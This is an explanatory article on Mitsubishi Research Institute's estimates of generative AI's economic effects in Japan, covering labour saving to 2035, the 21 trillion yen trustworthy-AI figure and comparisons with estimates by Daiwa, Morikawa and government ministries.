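# Mitsubishi Research Institute on generative AI and the Japanese economy

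## The institute and what its figures measure

Mitsubishi Research Institute, Inc. (三菱総合研究所, MRI) is a think tank and consultancy based in Tokyo. Since 2023 it has published estimates of how generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code on request, could affect the Japanese economy, along with proposals for government and firms. Its main figures are estimates of the labour that AI could save by 2035, measured in workers; the value added that more trustworthy AI could bring, put at 21 trillion yen; and the electricity that AI could consume by 2040. Its figures in yen do not all measure the same thing.

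### Ownership and clients

Twenty-seven companies put up the capital for MRI in 1970 to mark the centenary of the Mitsubishi business group. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, Mitsubishi Bank, Mitsubishi Corporation and Mitsubishi Electric took equal leading stakes, according to Mitsubishi Research Institute's annual securities report, *有価証券報告書* (2023). MRI's shares have traded on the Tokyo Stock Exchange since 2009, and it has no parent company. Its governance report, *コーポレートガバナンス* (2025), lists the largest Mitsubishi shareholders as Mitsubishi Corporation and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, with 6.07% each, and Mitsubishi Electric, with 5.62%. The six Mitsubishi companies among the ten largest shareholders, which also include Mitsubishi Chemical, Mitsubishi Materials and MUFG Bank, together held about 28% in September 2025.

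Two other organisations have similar names, but neither produced MRI's AI estimates. Mitsubishi UFJ Research and Consulting, like MRI, is a think tank and consultancy that publishes economic forecasts, but it belongs to Mitsubishi UFJ Financial Group, whose main bank owns only 3.14% of MRI. The Mitsubishi Economic Research Institute (三菱経済研究所) is a public-interest foundation.

MRI earns its income from contracts. It does policy research and planning for ministries and agencies in fields including transport, telecommunications, nursing care and energy. It also advises private companies on strategy, personnel systems and IT. As a second line of business, it builds and runs software for banks, manufacturers, retailers and schools, mostly through a subsidiary, Mitsubishi Research Institute DCS.

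Mitsubishi Research Institute's software business is larger than its research and consulting business. In its half-year results, *2026年９月期 第２四半期（中間期）決算短信〔日本基準〕(連結)* (2026), the company forecast group sales of 125 billion yen for the year to September 2026, up 2.9% from a little over 121 billion the year before. Research and consulting made up 47.1 billion yen of that earlier total, or just under two-fifths, according to *Think Tank & Consulting Services (TTC)* by the investor-data site Envalith.

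Government work is the steady part of the research business. In a typical contract, described in *三菱総合研究所、経済産業省「人的資本経営に関する調査及び普及啓発事業」を受託* (2024), the economy ministry pays Mitsubishi Research Institute to act as secretariat for a consortium of companies that want to improve how they manage and report on their staff.

Alongside its paid work, MRI publishes research and proposals on its own initiative. Its Policy and Economy Center (政策・経済センター) produces economic forecasts and long-range policy studies, and its staff present them to government committees. In January 2020 Yoko Takeda, the economist who then headed the center, presented MRI's vision of the world in 2050 to a committee on the long-term outlook for Japan's national land in *「未来社会構想2050」の概要* (武田, 2020). By December 2024 she ran the whole think tank division, and she commented on the outline of the next national energy plan in *次期エネルギー基本計画の骨格（案）に対する意見書*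 (武田, 2024).

### What MRI stands to gain

Mitsubishi Research Institute (MRI) is a listed company that gives research away, and its securities report explains why. The report describes research and proposals as the start of a chain that continues through support for policy design and business development and ends in systems and services that MRI operates for customers. A proposal that changes what ministries and firms want can therefore lead to work for MRI.

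MRI also sells AI technology. Its adoption service, "Lalasapo" (ララサポ), helps companies bring generative AI into their work. In July 2024 MRI extended the service to planners, salespeople and technical specialists, using tools it had built for its own consultants. One tool searches the web, and another drafts proposals and reports and lets the user step in at each stage. The announcement, Mitsubishi Research Institute's *生成AI技術の安全・迅速な導入を支援する「ララサポ」、企画・営業・専門技術職向けラインナップを拡充* (2024), opens with labour-market research that MRI uses to promote the service. MRI calculates that 17% of Japanese workers are in jobs that demand both creativity and analysis, compared with 25% in the United States and 39% in Britain. It argues that generative AI can help people move into such jobs, and that it can also take over the routine tasks involved and make people already in those jobs more creative.

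Two days later, Mitsubishi Research Institute's *生成AIを活用した業界動向レポートを期間限定で試行配信* (2024) announced a free six-week trial of industry reports that AI compiles from government press releases in as little as half a day. In July 2026, MRI added AI agents to its "MRI AI Intelligence" platform for corporate strategy, as クラウド Watch's *三菱総合研究所、AIエージェントの活用でサプライチェーンへの影響を評価する支援サービスを提供* (2026) reported. These programs, which carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, assess how an outside event would affect a client's supply chain and suggest countermeasures.

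Public policy also affects sales. In its results for the nine months to June 2024, *2024年９月期第３四半期決算短信*, Mitsubishi Research Institute told investors that it expected to benefit as government and business sped up digital transformation (DX, the rebuilding of work around digital technology) and green transformation (GX, the move to a low-carbon economy). The same passage mentions the debate over electricity for data centres and the company's own proposal on energy policy.

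MRI's 2023 securities report also lists risks that generative AI poses to the firm itself: a forced change of business model, competitors from unexpected industries and the loss of its competitive edge. On balance, though, MRI benefits if readers conclude that AI is worth adopting and that the state should support the change. That doesn't make any of its figures wrong, but it is a good reason to check which assumptions push a figure up and who chose them.

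### The publications

MRI's main publications on generative AI and the economy appeared over less than two years:

- **September 2023:** an estimate of the effect on jobs in 2035, and a study of data infrastructure.
- **August 2024:** the 21 trillion yen estimate for trustworthy AI, and projections of AI's electricity use.
- **February 2025:** a study of science policy.
- **May 2025:** a vision for Japan in 2040.
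- **June 2025:** a survey of companies.

### Output, value added and labour saving

Output is the total value of what firms produce, roughly their sales. Value added is output minus the goods and services a firm buys from other firms. Suppose a steelmaker sells a carmaker 1 million yen of steel, and the carmaker sells the finished car for 3 million. Output is 4 million yen, because the steel counts twice, once by itself and once as part of the car. Value added is 1 million yen at the steelmaker (ignoring what it bought from other firms) and 2 million at the carmaker, for a total of 3 million, the price of the car.

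Gross domestic product (GDP) is the total value added in the economy, plus taxes on products and minus subsidies on them. Real GDP removes the effect of price changes. An output figure is always larger than a GDP figure for the same event. If a headline gives only "trillions of yen", readers can't tell which of the two it is.

Labour productivity is value added per worker or per hour worked. Labour saving (省人化) is the number of workers' worth of labour that technology makes unnecessary. If productivity rises by 25% at a firm with 1,000 workers, 800 people can produce the same value added, so the labour saving is 200 workers' worth. In general, if productivity rises by a fraction *g*, a firm with *L* workers can free *L* × *g*/(1 + *g*) of them. Labour saving is not a forecast of dismissals, because the firm may have had 200 vacancies that it could not fill, or it may keep all 1,000 workers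 and sell a quarter more.

In that last case, the gain appears as higher value added and no labour is saved. The same productivity improvement can be measured as either labour saved or an increase in value added, so adding the two estimates risks counting it twice.

### The 2016 estimate

In 2016, MRI served as secretariat to a Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications study council on "AI networking", the spread of connected AI systems through the economy. The council counted the effects of robots, big data and internet-connected devices as part of this. Mitsubishi Research Institute's *ＡＩネットワーク化の経済効果試算結果* (2016) estimated that AI networking would add 121 trillion yen of output and 68 trillion yen of real GDP in 2045, compared with a baseline that MRI derived from the Cabinet Office's medium- and long-term projections.

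The calculation used a production function, a formula that gives the output of an economy or industry from its labour, its capital and the efficiency with which firms combine them. Economists often write it as *Y* = *A* × *F*(*K*, *L*), where *K* is capital, *L* is labour and *A* is efficiency. Because no one had data on what AI would do by 2045, MRI interviewed experts from companies, research institutes and universities between late January and early March 2016. It got at least five answers for each of seven sectors. MRI counted only direct effects, meaning greater efficiency and better products, and excluded new industries, extra leisure spending and any revival of regional economies.

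The results for 2045, in trillions of yen above the baseline, were as follows. (The published headline of 68 trillion drops the decimals.)

| Sector | Output, average case | Value added, average case | Value added, lowest to highest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture, forestry and fisheries | 3.8 | 2.1 | 0.3–3.5 |
| Manufacturing | 56.8 | 29.6 | 15.5–34.1 |
| Electricity, gas and water | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.1–3.2 |
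| Transport | 6.0 | 3.0 | 0.3–9.5 |
| Finance and insurance | 7.1 | 4.9 | 1.2–7.3 |
| Information and communications | 7.2 | 4.0 | 1.0–8.7 |
| Services and other industries | 36.6 | 23.8 | 4.7–44.8 |
| Total | 121.4 | 68.8 | 23.1–111.2 |

The gap between 121 trillion and 68 trillion yen arises mostly because output includes purchases from other firms and GDP does not. Subtracting the gains from the totals in MRI's tables gives a 2045 baseline of about 1,096 trillion yen of output and 616 trillion of value added, so even without AI, these purchases make up some 44% of output. With AI, output and GDP each rise 11% above their baselines. The 68 trillion yen figure is the one comparable with GDP or with other estimates of value added.

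The ratio of value added to output varies by sector. Manufacturers buy in many of their inputs, so in the baseline they keep only about 38 yen of value added per 100 yen of output, while the broad services group keeps 67. Manufacturing therefore accounts for nearly half of the extra output but a smaller share of the extra GDP. MRI's experts still expected manufacturers' value added to rise faster than their output, by 23% compared with 16%, which is consistent with AI cutting waste or letting them charge more for their products.

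The range of 23 to 111 trillion yen of GDP reflects differences between the experts' answers, not a statistical margin of error. In each sector, MRI used the answer that gave the most value added for the highest case, the answer that gave the least for the lowest case, and the mean for the average case. The sector figures in each case add up exactly to the total, so the 111 trillion figure assumes that the most optimistic expert is right in all seven sectors, and the 23 trillion figure assumes the same of the most pessimistic. Neither is likely, and combining the extremes makes the range wider than the experts' disagreement about a typical sector would suggest. However, with only about five experts per sector, the true figure could lie outside all their answers.

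Nearly half of the spread comes from services and other industries, which include shops, schools, hospitals, care homes and builders. The proportional gap is widest in transport, where the highest figure is about 35 times the lowest. In the highest case, the gain rises from 0.3 trillion yen in 2030 to 8.1 trillion in 2040, while in the lowest it never reaches 0.3 trillion. MRI's scenario for transport depends on self-driving lorries, driverless taxis and on-demand buses, so the experts were in effect disagreeing about whether driverless vehicles would arrive.

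The scenarios for the other sectors also reflect their time. They cover made-to-order mass production, industrial robots, smart meters, automated investment advice and online recommendations. None includes software that writes reports or code, though office work of that kind is central to what MRI now sells. The 2016 figure therefore can't be treated as an earlier estimate of what the later figures measure.

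In its average case, Mitsubishi Research Institute expected most of the benefit to come early, with GDP 47.9 trillion yen, or 8.5%, above the baseline by 2025 and the gain growing more slowly towards 2045. The 2025 figure can now be compared with what happened, but it cannot be tested cleanly because nobody can observe the baseline. Still, Japan's economy grew slowly in the nine years to 2025, and it would be hard to find a gain of that size from AI and robots in that period.

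## Jobs in 2035: labour saved, shortages and mismatch

In September 2023, Mitsubishi Research Institute (MRI) estimated that Japan would be short of 1.9 million workers in 2035, even after digital technology had saved the labour of 9.7 million workers. It also expected a mismatch of 4.8 million between the workers available and the jobs on offer in particular industries and occupations. The estimates appeared in *スキル可視化で開く日本の労働市場*, a proposal for labour-market reform based on joint research with Lightcast, an American company that analyses online job advertisements.

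### The balance for 2035

MRI starts from the 66.8 million people employed in 2020 and estimates how the supply of workers and the demand for them will change by 2035.

| Change from 2020 to 2035 | Millions of workers |
|---|---|
| Older workers leaving | −22.8 |
| New graduates entering | +17.8 |
| Higher participation in work | +2.5 |
| **Change in supply** | **−2.4** |
| Workers needed to maintain economic activity | +2.0 |
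| Workers needed to carry out DX | +4.7 |
| Workers needed to carry out GX | +2.7 |
| Workers needed to revive the semiconductor industry | +0.2 |
| Labour saved by DX, including generative AI | −9.7 |
| Jobs lost through GX | −0.3 |
| **Change in demand** | **−0.5** |

Supply falls by 1.9 million more than demand, and that difference is the shortage. MRI rounds each item to the nearest 100,000, so the items don't add up exactly to the totals. Adding the rounded items would give a shortage of 2.1 million.

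The table lists DX twice because it saves 9.7 million workers' worth of labour but takes 4.7 million people to carry out, reducing demand for workers by a net 5 million. The shortage depends heavily on industrial policy. Without the 2.9 million workers needed for GX and semiconductors, MRI's projected shortage would become a surplus of about 1 million.

Generative AI accounts for at least 4.6 million of the 9.7 million, so adding the two figures would count the same labour twice. If generative AI saved no labour and the other items stayed the same, the shortage would be 6.5 million.

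The saving of 9.7 million workers is less dramatic than it may sound, because it corresponds to a productivity gain of about 0.9% a year. By the table's figures, Japan would need about 76 million workers in 2035 without the saving and 66 million with it, a gain of roughly 15% over 15 years.

MRI calls the 4.6 million a low estimate, but its release doesn't show the calculation. Its analysis of individual occupations shows its approach, which is to divide each occupation into tasks using the American database O*NET and identify those that generative AI could perform. Recruit's *カレッジマネジメント* (2026), a magazine for university managers, published two of the results. Generative AI could perform 9 of a computer systems analyst's 23 tasks, and those 9 take up 50% of working hours. For an IT project manager, whose work involves more communication and negotiation, it could perform 2 of 22 tasks, which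 take up 6% of working hours.

MRI takes its method from a 2023 study by Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock. They asked whether a language model could at least halve the time a person needs for a task, which is easier than doing the whole task. Counting all the hours spent on such tasks as saved would therefore exaggerate the saving, and firms may not adopt the technology even where it works. On the other hand, AI has become much more capable since 2023.

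### How a mismatch can exceed a shortage

Suppose a town has 100 clerks and 50 electricians, but its employers need 70 clerks and 90 electricians. The town has 150 workers for 160 jobs, a net shortage of 10. Thirty clerks have no clerical work, while 40 electrician jobs are vacant. The mismatch is 30, because retraining those clerks as electricians would fill 30 of the vacancies and leave only the net shortage of 10.

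Mitsubishi Research Institute (MRI) presents its mismatch of 4.8 million workers as additional to the overall shortage of 1.9 million, which fits this way of counting. On that reading, 4.8 million workers would be in occupations or industries with too few jobs for them, while employers elsewhere would have 6.7 million vacancies. However, in a December 2023 announcement about its job-matching service, JOBMINEs, MRI called the 1.9 million a "mismatch".

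The size of a mismatch also depends on how finely researchers divide the labour market. A surplus of one kind of engineer and a shortage of another cancel out if both count as "engineers". Totals from studies that use different categories are therefore hard to compare.

Japan already has labour shortages in some occupations and surpluses in others. Mitsubishi UFJ Research and Consulting's *人手不足の処方箋はある* (2023) put openings per applicant at about six in construction and three in care work, driving and food service, compared with 0.4 in clerical work and an average of 1.2.

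Generative AI could widen the gap because it helps most with office work. In *生成AIは人手不足の打開策となるか* (2026), Mitsubishi UFJ Research and Consulting found that about 40% of information and communications companies and about 20% of retailers had introduced it by 2025. Adoption was low in construction and transport, where labour is especially short. Much of the work in those industries is physical or specialised, and firms hold less of their data in digital form.

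### MRI's earlier forecast

MRI warned of a mismatch before generative AI came into wide use. It published a forecast for 2030 in July 2018 and explained the method in *職の大ミスマッチ時代を乗り越える人材戦略* (2019). Its researchers wrote 15 scenarios for how AI, robots and connected devices would change industries, and estimated the jobs gained and lost in each. They then compared demand for labour with a forecast of supply based on population projections and past trends.

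The institute expected automation to remove 7.3 million jobs between 2015 and 2030 and new technology to create 4 million. Labour supply would fall by 2.9 million, less than the net loss of jobs, so Japan would move from a shortage to a surplus of about 400,000 workers. Yoko Takeda's presentation to a labour ministry council (2019) showed a surplus of 1.2 million clerical workers and 900,000 production workers, but a shortage of 1.7 million specialists.

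MRI's earlier forecast had an overall surplus of workers, but its 2023 report has a shortage, even though labour saving rises from 7.3 million jobs to the equivalent of 9.7 million workers. The main reason is that the number of additional workers needed rises from 4 million to 9.6 million, partly because MRI now lists GX and semiconductors. Both forecasts have a large mismatch. These comparisons are only approximate because the periods and categories differ.

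### A shared vocabulary of skills

To reduce the mismatch, MRI proposes describing jobs, courses and workers' abilities in the same terms. A clerk could then see which of their skills carry over to another occupation, which they lack and where to learn them. Lightcast builds such a vocabulary from job advertisements in countries including the United States, Britain and Singapore. It uses the data to measure how similar occupations are, which skills technology is making obsolete and how much extra pay a skill brings.

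MRI applied the approach to the semiconductor industry, where it expected that hiring only new graduates would leave 116,000 jobs unfilled by 2035. According to *カレッジマネジメント*, MRI's researchers simulated people with similar skills moving in from other industries. Production workers remained the hardest to find.

The 2023 report makes six proposals:

1. Improve the quality of job advertisements.
2. Develop better methods for extracting skills from them.
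3. Link industry and occupational skill lists to job tag, the labour ministry's public database of occupations.
4. Connect skills to degrees and course credits.
5. Use skills data to draw workers back to regional areas.
6. Have companies map their own skill lists onto the shared vocabulary and compare themselves with the wider market.

The first proposal addresses a problem for the whole plan, which is that Japanese job advertisements often leave out the skills and experience required. The report acknowledges this in a passage quoted in *Skills-Based Hiring in Japan*, an article by Bittle on Lightcast's website. Many employers hire graduates in bulk and expect to train them over a long career, so they have had little reason to specify skills. Low job mobility is therefore one reason why the data meant to help workers change jobs is poor.

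MRI also has a commercial interest in this remedy. It supplies JOBMINEs to recruitment agents and has a labour ministry contract, which it announced in June 2024, to promote the use of job tag.

The economy ministry (経済産業省) has since adopted a similar approach. *2040年の就業構造推計（改訂版）と人材需給ミスマッチを踏まえた取組について* (2026) describes how the ministry uses AI to extract about 1,300 skills from the job tag website and company advertisements. The ministry rates each skill's importance to an occupation from 0 to 4, and plans to link skills to courses, vacancies and pay.

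### Whether information would move workers

Pay matters because workers need a reason to retrain. The Cabinet Office's *労働移動に係る現状と課題* (2024) describes wages as the signal that should draw scarce labour to more productive or understaffed parts of the economy. MRI's 2019 presentation suggests that this signal is weak in Japan. It compared average pay across occupations with how creative, rather than routine, the work was. This measure accounted for about 48% of the variation in pay in the United States but only 24% in Japan. MRI then listed pay that reflects a worker's contribution as one of four conditions for reducing the mismatch, along with better occupational data.

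Employers may also hesitate to make workers' skills visible. *第３回 Society 5.0 時代のデジタル人材育成に関する検討会 議事要旨* records a December 2024 economy ministry panel where an MRI researcher was one of the guest speakers. A participant said some companies feared losing staff if they used tools that make skills visible. The participant also described Japanese workers as relatively passive and asked how to get them to register their skills. The reply was that many white-collar workers had already signed up with job-change services, so withholding the tools would not necessarily stop them from leaving.

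Some of the mismatch is within companies. In *拡大する人材ミスマッチとそれへの対応* (2025), Hisashi Yamada of Hosei University and the Japan Research Institute described firms that are short of staff overall but feel they have too many middle-aged and older employees. A shared vocabulary could help these firms reassign people, provided the firms are willing to change established careers and pay scales.

Better information would probably help most where two jobs need similar skills and the new one pays at least as well. It would do less for a Tokyo clerk considering lower-paid care work in another region. MRI's release doesn't estimate how much of the 4.8 million mismatch its proposals would remove.

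### Later projections

The economy ministry (経済産業省), in *2040年の就業構造推計（改訂版）について* (2026), expects no large overall shortage of workers in 2040. It projects that the number of people in work will fall from 67.1 million in 2022 to 63 million, while AI, robots and retraining reduce the number the economy needs. To estimate demand, the ministry assumes strong investment and real economic growth of 1.7% a year. It divides each industry's workers into occupations using past trends, then adjusts for how far technology could automate each occupation.

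The ministry still expects a surplus of 4.37 million clerical workers, alongside shortages of 1.81 million specialists and 2.6 million workers in production, construction, services and other hands-on jobs. The specialist figure is the net of a shortage of 3.39 million people able to put AI and robots to use and a surplus of about 1.6 million other specialists. The ministry also expects a surplus of 1.93 million workers in greater Tokyo and shortages in Hokkaido, Tohoku and several other regions.

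Faster progress in AI could turn this rough balance into a surplus. In the ministry's main projection, demand for clerical workers is 10.4 million in 2040, but in a faster-AI case it is only 6.8 million. That would add 3.6 million to the clerical surplus, although demand for people who can use AI and robots might also rise.

Takuya Hoshino of Dai-ichi Life Research Institute, in *AIは誰の仕事を奪うのか* (2026), tested the effect of AI more directly by comparing three scenarios. His figures show the change in the labour balance since 2025, in millions of workers:

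| Scenario | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further spread of AI | −1.8 | −8.1 | −15.7 |
| Software AI | +1.1 | +2.3 | +2.7 |
| Software AI and robots | +1.7 | +7.5 | +13.4 |

Hoshino assumes that software could eventually replace an average of 25% of labour demand and robots another 15%. He chose these figures after reviewing earlier studies, and used job tag data to distribute the effect among occupations. Software reaches 20% of its full effect in 2030, 60% in 2040 and 100% in 2050. Robots start more slowly but also reach their full effect in 2050.

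The results are sensitive to these choices. If software replaced about 21% of labour demand instead of 25%, the software-only surplus in 2050 would disappear. Hoshino also leaves out new jobs that AI creates. Adding the 4.7 million workers MRI thinks DX will need would turn his 2.7 million surplus into a shortage of 2 million.

Robots have their largest effect on the mismatch. With software alone, Hoshino expects 8.2 million surplus workers in some occupations in 2050 and 5.5 million unfilled jobs in others. Adding robots raises the surplus to 15.3 million but cuts the unfilled jobs to 1.9 million, because machines do much of the work in farming, driving and food production. The shortage of 610,000 care workers remains, since he assumes robots cannot easily provide personal care.

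MRI researcher 山藤昌志 told *カレッジマネジメント* that the 2023 estimate had not allowed for advances in AI agents or the use of robots. MRI's latest estimate includes both and shows an overall surplus of workers in 2040. 山藤 expects the surplus to be concentrated in large cities, which have many clerical and managerial jobs, while regional areas remain short of people for physical work.

Other forecasters still expect large shortages. Recruit Works Institute (リクルートワークス研究所) projected in 2023 that Japan would lack 3.4 million workers in 2030 and 11 million in 2040, and proposed thorough automation as one response. Nomura Research Institute's *人的資本経営に求められる労働需給将来推計* (2026) also projects a shortage of about 11 million in 2040.

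The number of workers available is uncertain too. Persol Research and Consulting and Chuo University forecast a shortage equivalent to 3.84 million workers in 2035, as Jiji Press (時事通信) reported in *労働力、384万人不足 35年推計、働き方改革も影響* (2024). They expect employment to rise to 71.2 million, partly because more women, older people and foreigners will work, but they also expect average hours to fall by 8.8%. MRI's supply figure for the same year is 64.4 million, and the difference of nearly 7 million people is larger than the shortage in either forecast.

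### Coverage of the report

The article in *カレッジマネジメント* reprints MRI's chart and relies on interviews with two MRI researchers. It adds useful details, such as the estimates' omission of agents and robots, but no outside economist assesses the estimates. It also includes the economy ministry's figures for 2040 without explaining why the ministry expects no large overall shortage. Bittle's summary of the report's argument and proposals isn't independent either, because Bittle wrote it for Lightcast, which helped produce the research.

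## Trustworthy AI and the 21 trillion yen estimate

In August 2024, MRI estimated that more trustworthy generative AI could create about 21 trillion yen of value added in five Japanese industries. MRI uses "trustworthiness" (信頼性) to mean accuracy, safety, security and accountability. Its jobs estimate a year earlier dealt with how much work the technology could do, whereas this one started from the problem that most people who wanted to use generative AI at work were not using it.

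### The June 2024 survey

In June 2024, Mitsubishi Research Institute surveyed about 10,000 people working in manufacturing, information and communications, wholesale and retail, health and welfare, or education. More than half wanted to use generative AI in their jobs, but only 14.6% were using it.

MRI found two main obstacles. Many companies had not given employees what they needed to use AI, such as internal rules and support, and more than 60% of respondents had concerns about trustworthiness. MRI expected companies to provide the rules and support over time, leaving trustworthiness as the biggest obstacle.

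That last step is MRI's inference. People can worry about leaks or wrong answers and still use AI, so worry has not stopped all of the 60% from using it. People who want to use AI may also find it hard to change how they work.

A similar survey gives some idea of how quickly people who expect to use AI start using it. Masayuki Morikawa, an economist at the government-backed Research Institute of Economy, Trade and Industry (RIETI), reported in *人工知能・ロボットと生産性・労働市場* (2025) that 11.7% of workers used AI in November 2024 and another 35.5% expected to. A year later, 22.3% used it. If the two samples are comparable, about three in ten of those who expected to use AI had started within a year.

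### From survey answers to yen

MRI built its own model to estimate the value added, which it treats as equivalent to a gain in productivity. The release gives neither the formula nor a year by which the gain would arrive. Any calculation of this kind has to combine how many people would use AI, how much of their work they would use it for, how much more they would produce and how large their industry is.

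The five industries produce about half of Japan's GDP, or some 300 trillion yen a year, so by a rough calculation 21 trillion yen is about 7% of their value added. If half of their workers used AI, each user would have to become 14% more productive on average. That would happen if, for example, AI saved 35% of the time on 40% of each user's tasks. In Morikawa's survey, the actual gain in late 2024 was 3.7% per user. To reach 21 trillion yen, more people would therefore have to use AI, and they would have to use it for much more of their work.

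Accuracy matters most for this. MRI attributes about 6 trillion yen to it, which appears to be part of the 21 trillion. MRI found that if AI were more accurate, many users who now use it as a sounding board or for preparatory work would probably give it whole tasks that a person only supervises.

Suppose a report takes an hour to write by hand. AI drafts it in 5 minutes, but the employee needs 40 minutes to check and correct the draft, so the saving is 15 minutes. If the draft is reliable enough to check in 10 minutes, the saving rises to 45 minutes. The extra 30 minutes come from less checking, since the AI takes just as long to write the draft.

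### What the headline leaves out

MRI attributes the whole 21 trillion yen to trustworthiness in the release's headline, but in the text it also credits better conditions for using AI inside companies. The title of the accompanying chart is broader still, referring to the value added from using generative AI in the five industries.

The wording leaves some doubt about whether 21 trillion yen is the total gain or only what trustworthiness adds to better working conditions. The chart title fits the total better. If 21 trillion is the total, the part due to trustworthiness is at least the 6 trillion yen from accuracy but less than 21 trillion, because some of the gain would come from internal rules, training and support.

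The estimate is also not a forecast of GDP. It leaves out construction, transport, finance and public administration, among other sectors. MRI doesn't mention subtracting the cost of making AI more accurate or of having outsiders evaluate it. Because the figure represents a productivity gain, it overlaps with the labour saving in MRI's estimate for 2035. Like the 2016 estimate of GDP, though, it measures value added, not output.

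### Daiwa's two estimates

The Daiwa Institute of Research, the think tank of the Daiwa Securities group, published a much larger figure less than three months later. In *生成AIが日本経済に与える影響の計量分析*, Tanaka and Nitta (2024) estimated that generative AI would raise Japan's GDP by 16.2%.

They used a general equilibrium model, which works out production, wages, employment and investment together. It divides workers into those whose jobs AI can largely automate, such as general clerks, and everyone else. In slightly simplified notation, production has two stages:

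*Z* = [*b*·*R*^*s* + (1 − *b*)·(*aK*)^*s*]^(1/*s*)

*Y* = *A*·[*c*·*N*^*t* + (1 − *c*)·*Z*^*t*]^(1/*t*)

Replaceable workers *R* and capital *K* produce an intermediate good *Z*. Other workers *N* use *Z* to produce final output *Y*. The numbers *b* and *c* are weights, and *s* and *t* set how easily one input can replace another. Better AI raises *a*, the effectiveness of capital, which puts capital in competition with *R* but makes *N* more valuable. The model also includes the time workers and employers take to find each other.

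The size of the result comes mostly from one assumption. Tanaka and Nitta took from Goldman Sachs an estimate that generative AI would raise labour productivity in advanced economies by 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years. That compounds to about 16%, and they set the improvement in technology to match it. The model then produced a 16.2% rise in GDP.

Their sensitivity tests support this. With a tenth of the replaceable workers retrained, GDP rose by 18.5%. Halving or doubling how easily AI replaces workers changed this only to 18.0% or 18.8%. The model mainly adds an account of who gains and who loses. Wages rose 11.2% for the less replaceable workers and fell 7.3% for the others, and unemployment moved in opposite directions for the two groups.

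The 16.2% figure also doesn't show the timing of the change, because it compares an economy without generative AI to one that has fully adjusted to ten years of widespread use. The model leaves out population ageing and any new occupations that AI creates.

In August 2026 Daiwa used a different method and got a much smaller effect from generative AI alone. *AI活用で日本経済はどう変わるのか？* (Tamura, Yamaguchi, Nitta and colleagues, 2026) builds on estimates by OECD economists. The basic calculation multiplies a 30% productivity gain for workers who use AI by the share of tasks that AI could help with and by the share of firms that adopt it in earnest.

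The results cover the ten years to 2034:

| Case | Share of tasks AI could help with | Firms with AI in core work by 2034 | Extra productivity growth, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI only | 50% | About 25% | 0.5 |
| With robots and other "physical AI" | 80% | About 25% | 0.9 |
| With physical AI and faster adoption | 80% | About 40% | 1.5 |

The calculation multiplies by the adoption rate, so raising adoption from 25% to 40% increases the effect by a factor of 1.6, which accounts for nearly all the rise from 0.9 to 1.5.

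Over ten years, 0.5 percentage points a year compounds to about 5%, and 1.5 points to about 16%. Daiwa's 2026 method therefore produces the productivity gain that Daiwa assumed for generative AI in 2024 only when robots and fast adoption are added.

### Morikawa's calculation

Morikawa surveyed workers to estimate how much AI had already raised productivity. In the November 2024 survey, AI users reported what share of their tasks they used it for and how much more efficient it made them at those tasks. Multiplying the two gives each user's productivity gain.

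In the column *人工知能の生産性効果*, Morikawa put the average share of tasks at 11.5% and the average efficiency gain at 18.4%. Multiplying those averages gives 2.1%, but the average gain per user was 3.7%. It was higher because Morikawa multiplied each worker's answers before averaging, and people who used AI more also tended to gain more from it.

For example, one worker might use AI for 2% of tasks with a 10% gain, and another for 20% of tasks with a 30% gain. Their productivity would rise by 0.2% and 6%, an average of 3.1%. Multiplying their average share of tasks, 11%, by their average gain, 20%, would give only 2.2%.

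If 11.7% of workers gain 3.7% and the rest, who don't use AI, gain nothing, productivity across all workers rises by about 0.43%. Morikawa got 0.5% by giving more weight to higher-paid workers, because the same percentage gain is worth more when they make it. The sample had too many men, older workers and people in the machinery industry, where AI use was high. Correcting for this reduced the share of workers using AI to 9.3% and the effect to 0.4%.

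The effect grew quickly. Morikawa's *経済成長戦略と生産性* (2026) gives the results of a second survey, of 5,680 workers:

| | November 2024 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers using AI | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Share of users' tasks | 11.5% | 15.9% |
| Efficiency gain on those tasks | 18.4% | 24.4% |
| Productivity gain per user | 3.7% | 6.2% |
| Gain across the economy | 0.5% | 1.4% |

A minority of heavy users accounts for much of this. The median user's productivity gain in 2025 was only 1.5%, and about two-thirds used AI for at most a tenth of their tasks.

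Workers may misjudge how much time they save, and a small group of heavy users can change the total considerably. An earlier Morikawa paper, *人工知能・ロボットのマクロ経済効果* (2024), found only about 8% of workers using AI but put the effect at 0.5–0.6%, slightly more than the November 2024 survey did. Still, the method has the advantage of measuring use across the whole job. Experiments on single tasks find bigger effects, such as a 40% cut in writing time, but few people spend their whole day on such a task.

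In *How Much Does AI Raise Productivity?*, Morikawa expects growing use of AI to raise labour productivity by about 0.3% a year over the next several years. AI was already contributing to growth, so this would speed growth up by only about 0.1 percentage points. Using AI in research and development could add about another 0.1 points. The combined speed-up of 0.2 points is small compared with Daiwa's figures but sizeable for Japan, where productivity has been growing by less than 0.5% a year.

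### Why the estimates don't form a ranking

| Estimate | Result | What it measures | What it depends on most |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRI, 2024 | 21 trillion yen | Value added in five industries | How people would use AI if it were more trustworthy |
| Tanaka and Nitta, 2024 | 16.2% | Potential GDP with generative AI, compared with none | Goldman Sachs's productivity estimate |
| Tamura and colleagues, 2026 | 0.5–1.5 points a year | Labour productivity growth to 2034 | Adoption, and whether robots count |
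| Morikawa, 2025 survey | 1.4% | Labour productivity already gained | Workers' own reports |

The MRI, Daiwa and Morikawa estimates could all be right, because they measure different things even when expressed as shares of GDP. MRI's 21 trillion yen, about 3.5% of GDP, covers half the economy under conditions that did not yet exist. Daiwa's 16.2% describes an economy after a decade of widespread use, and Morikawa's 1.4% is a gain that workers reported in 2025.

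Other consultancies have published larger estimates. Public First estimated that AI could add 53 trillion yen, or 9%, to Japan's gross value added. Access Partnership's *The Economic Impact of Generative AI* put the potential at 148.7 trillion yen of "productive capacity", equal to a quarter of GDP in 2022. Capacity is what the country could produce, and firms may not use all of it.

### Reception

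The business press seems to have paid almost no attention to the 21 trillion yen figure. It has not become a standard number in policy debate either, and two prominent documents use other estimates.

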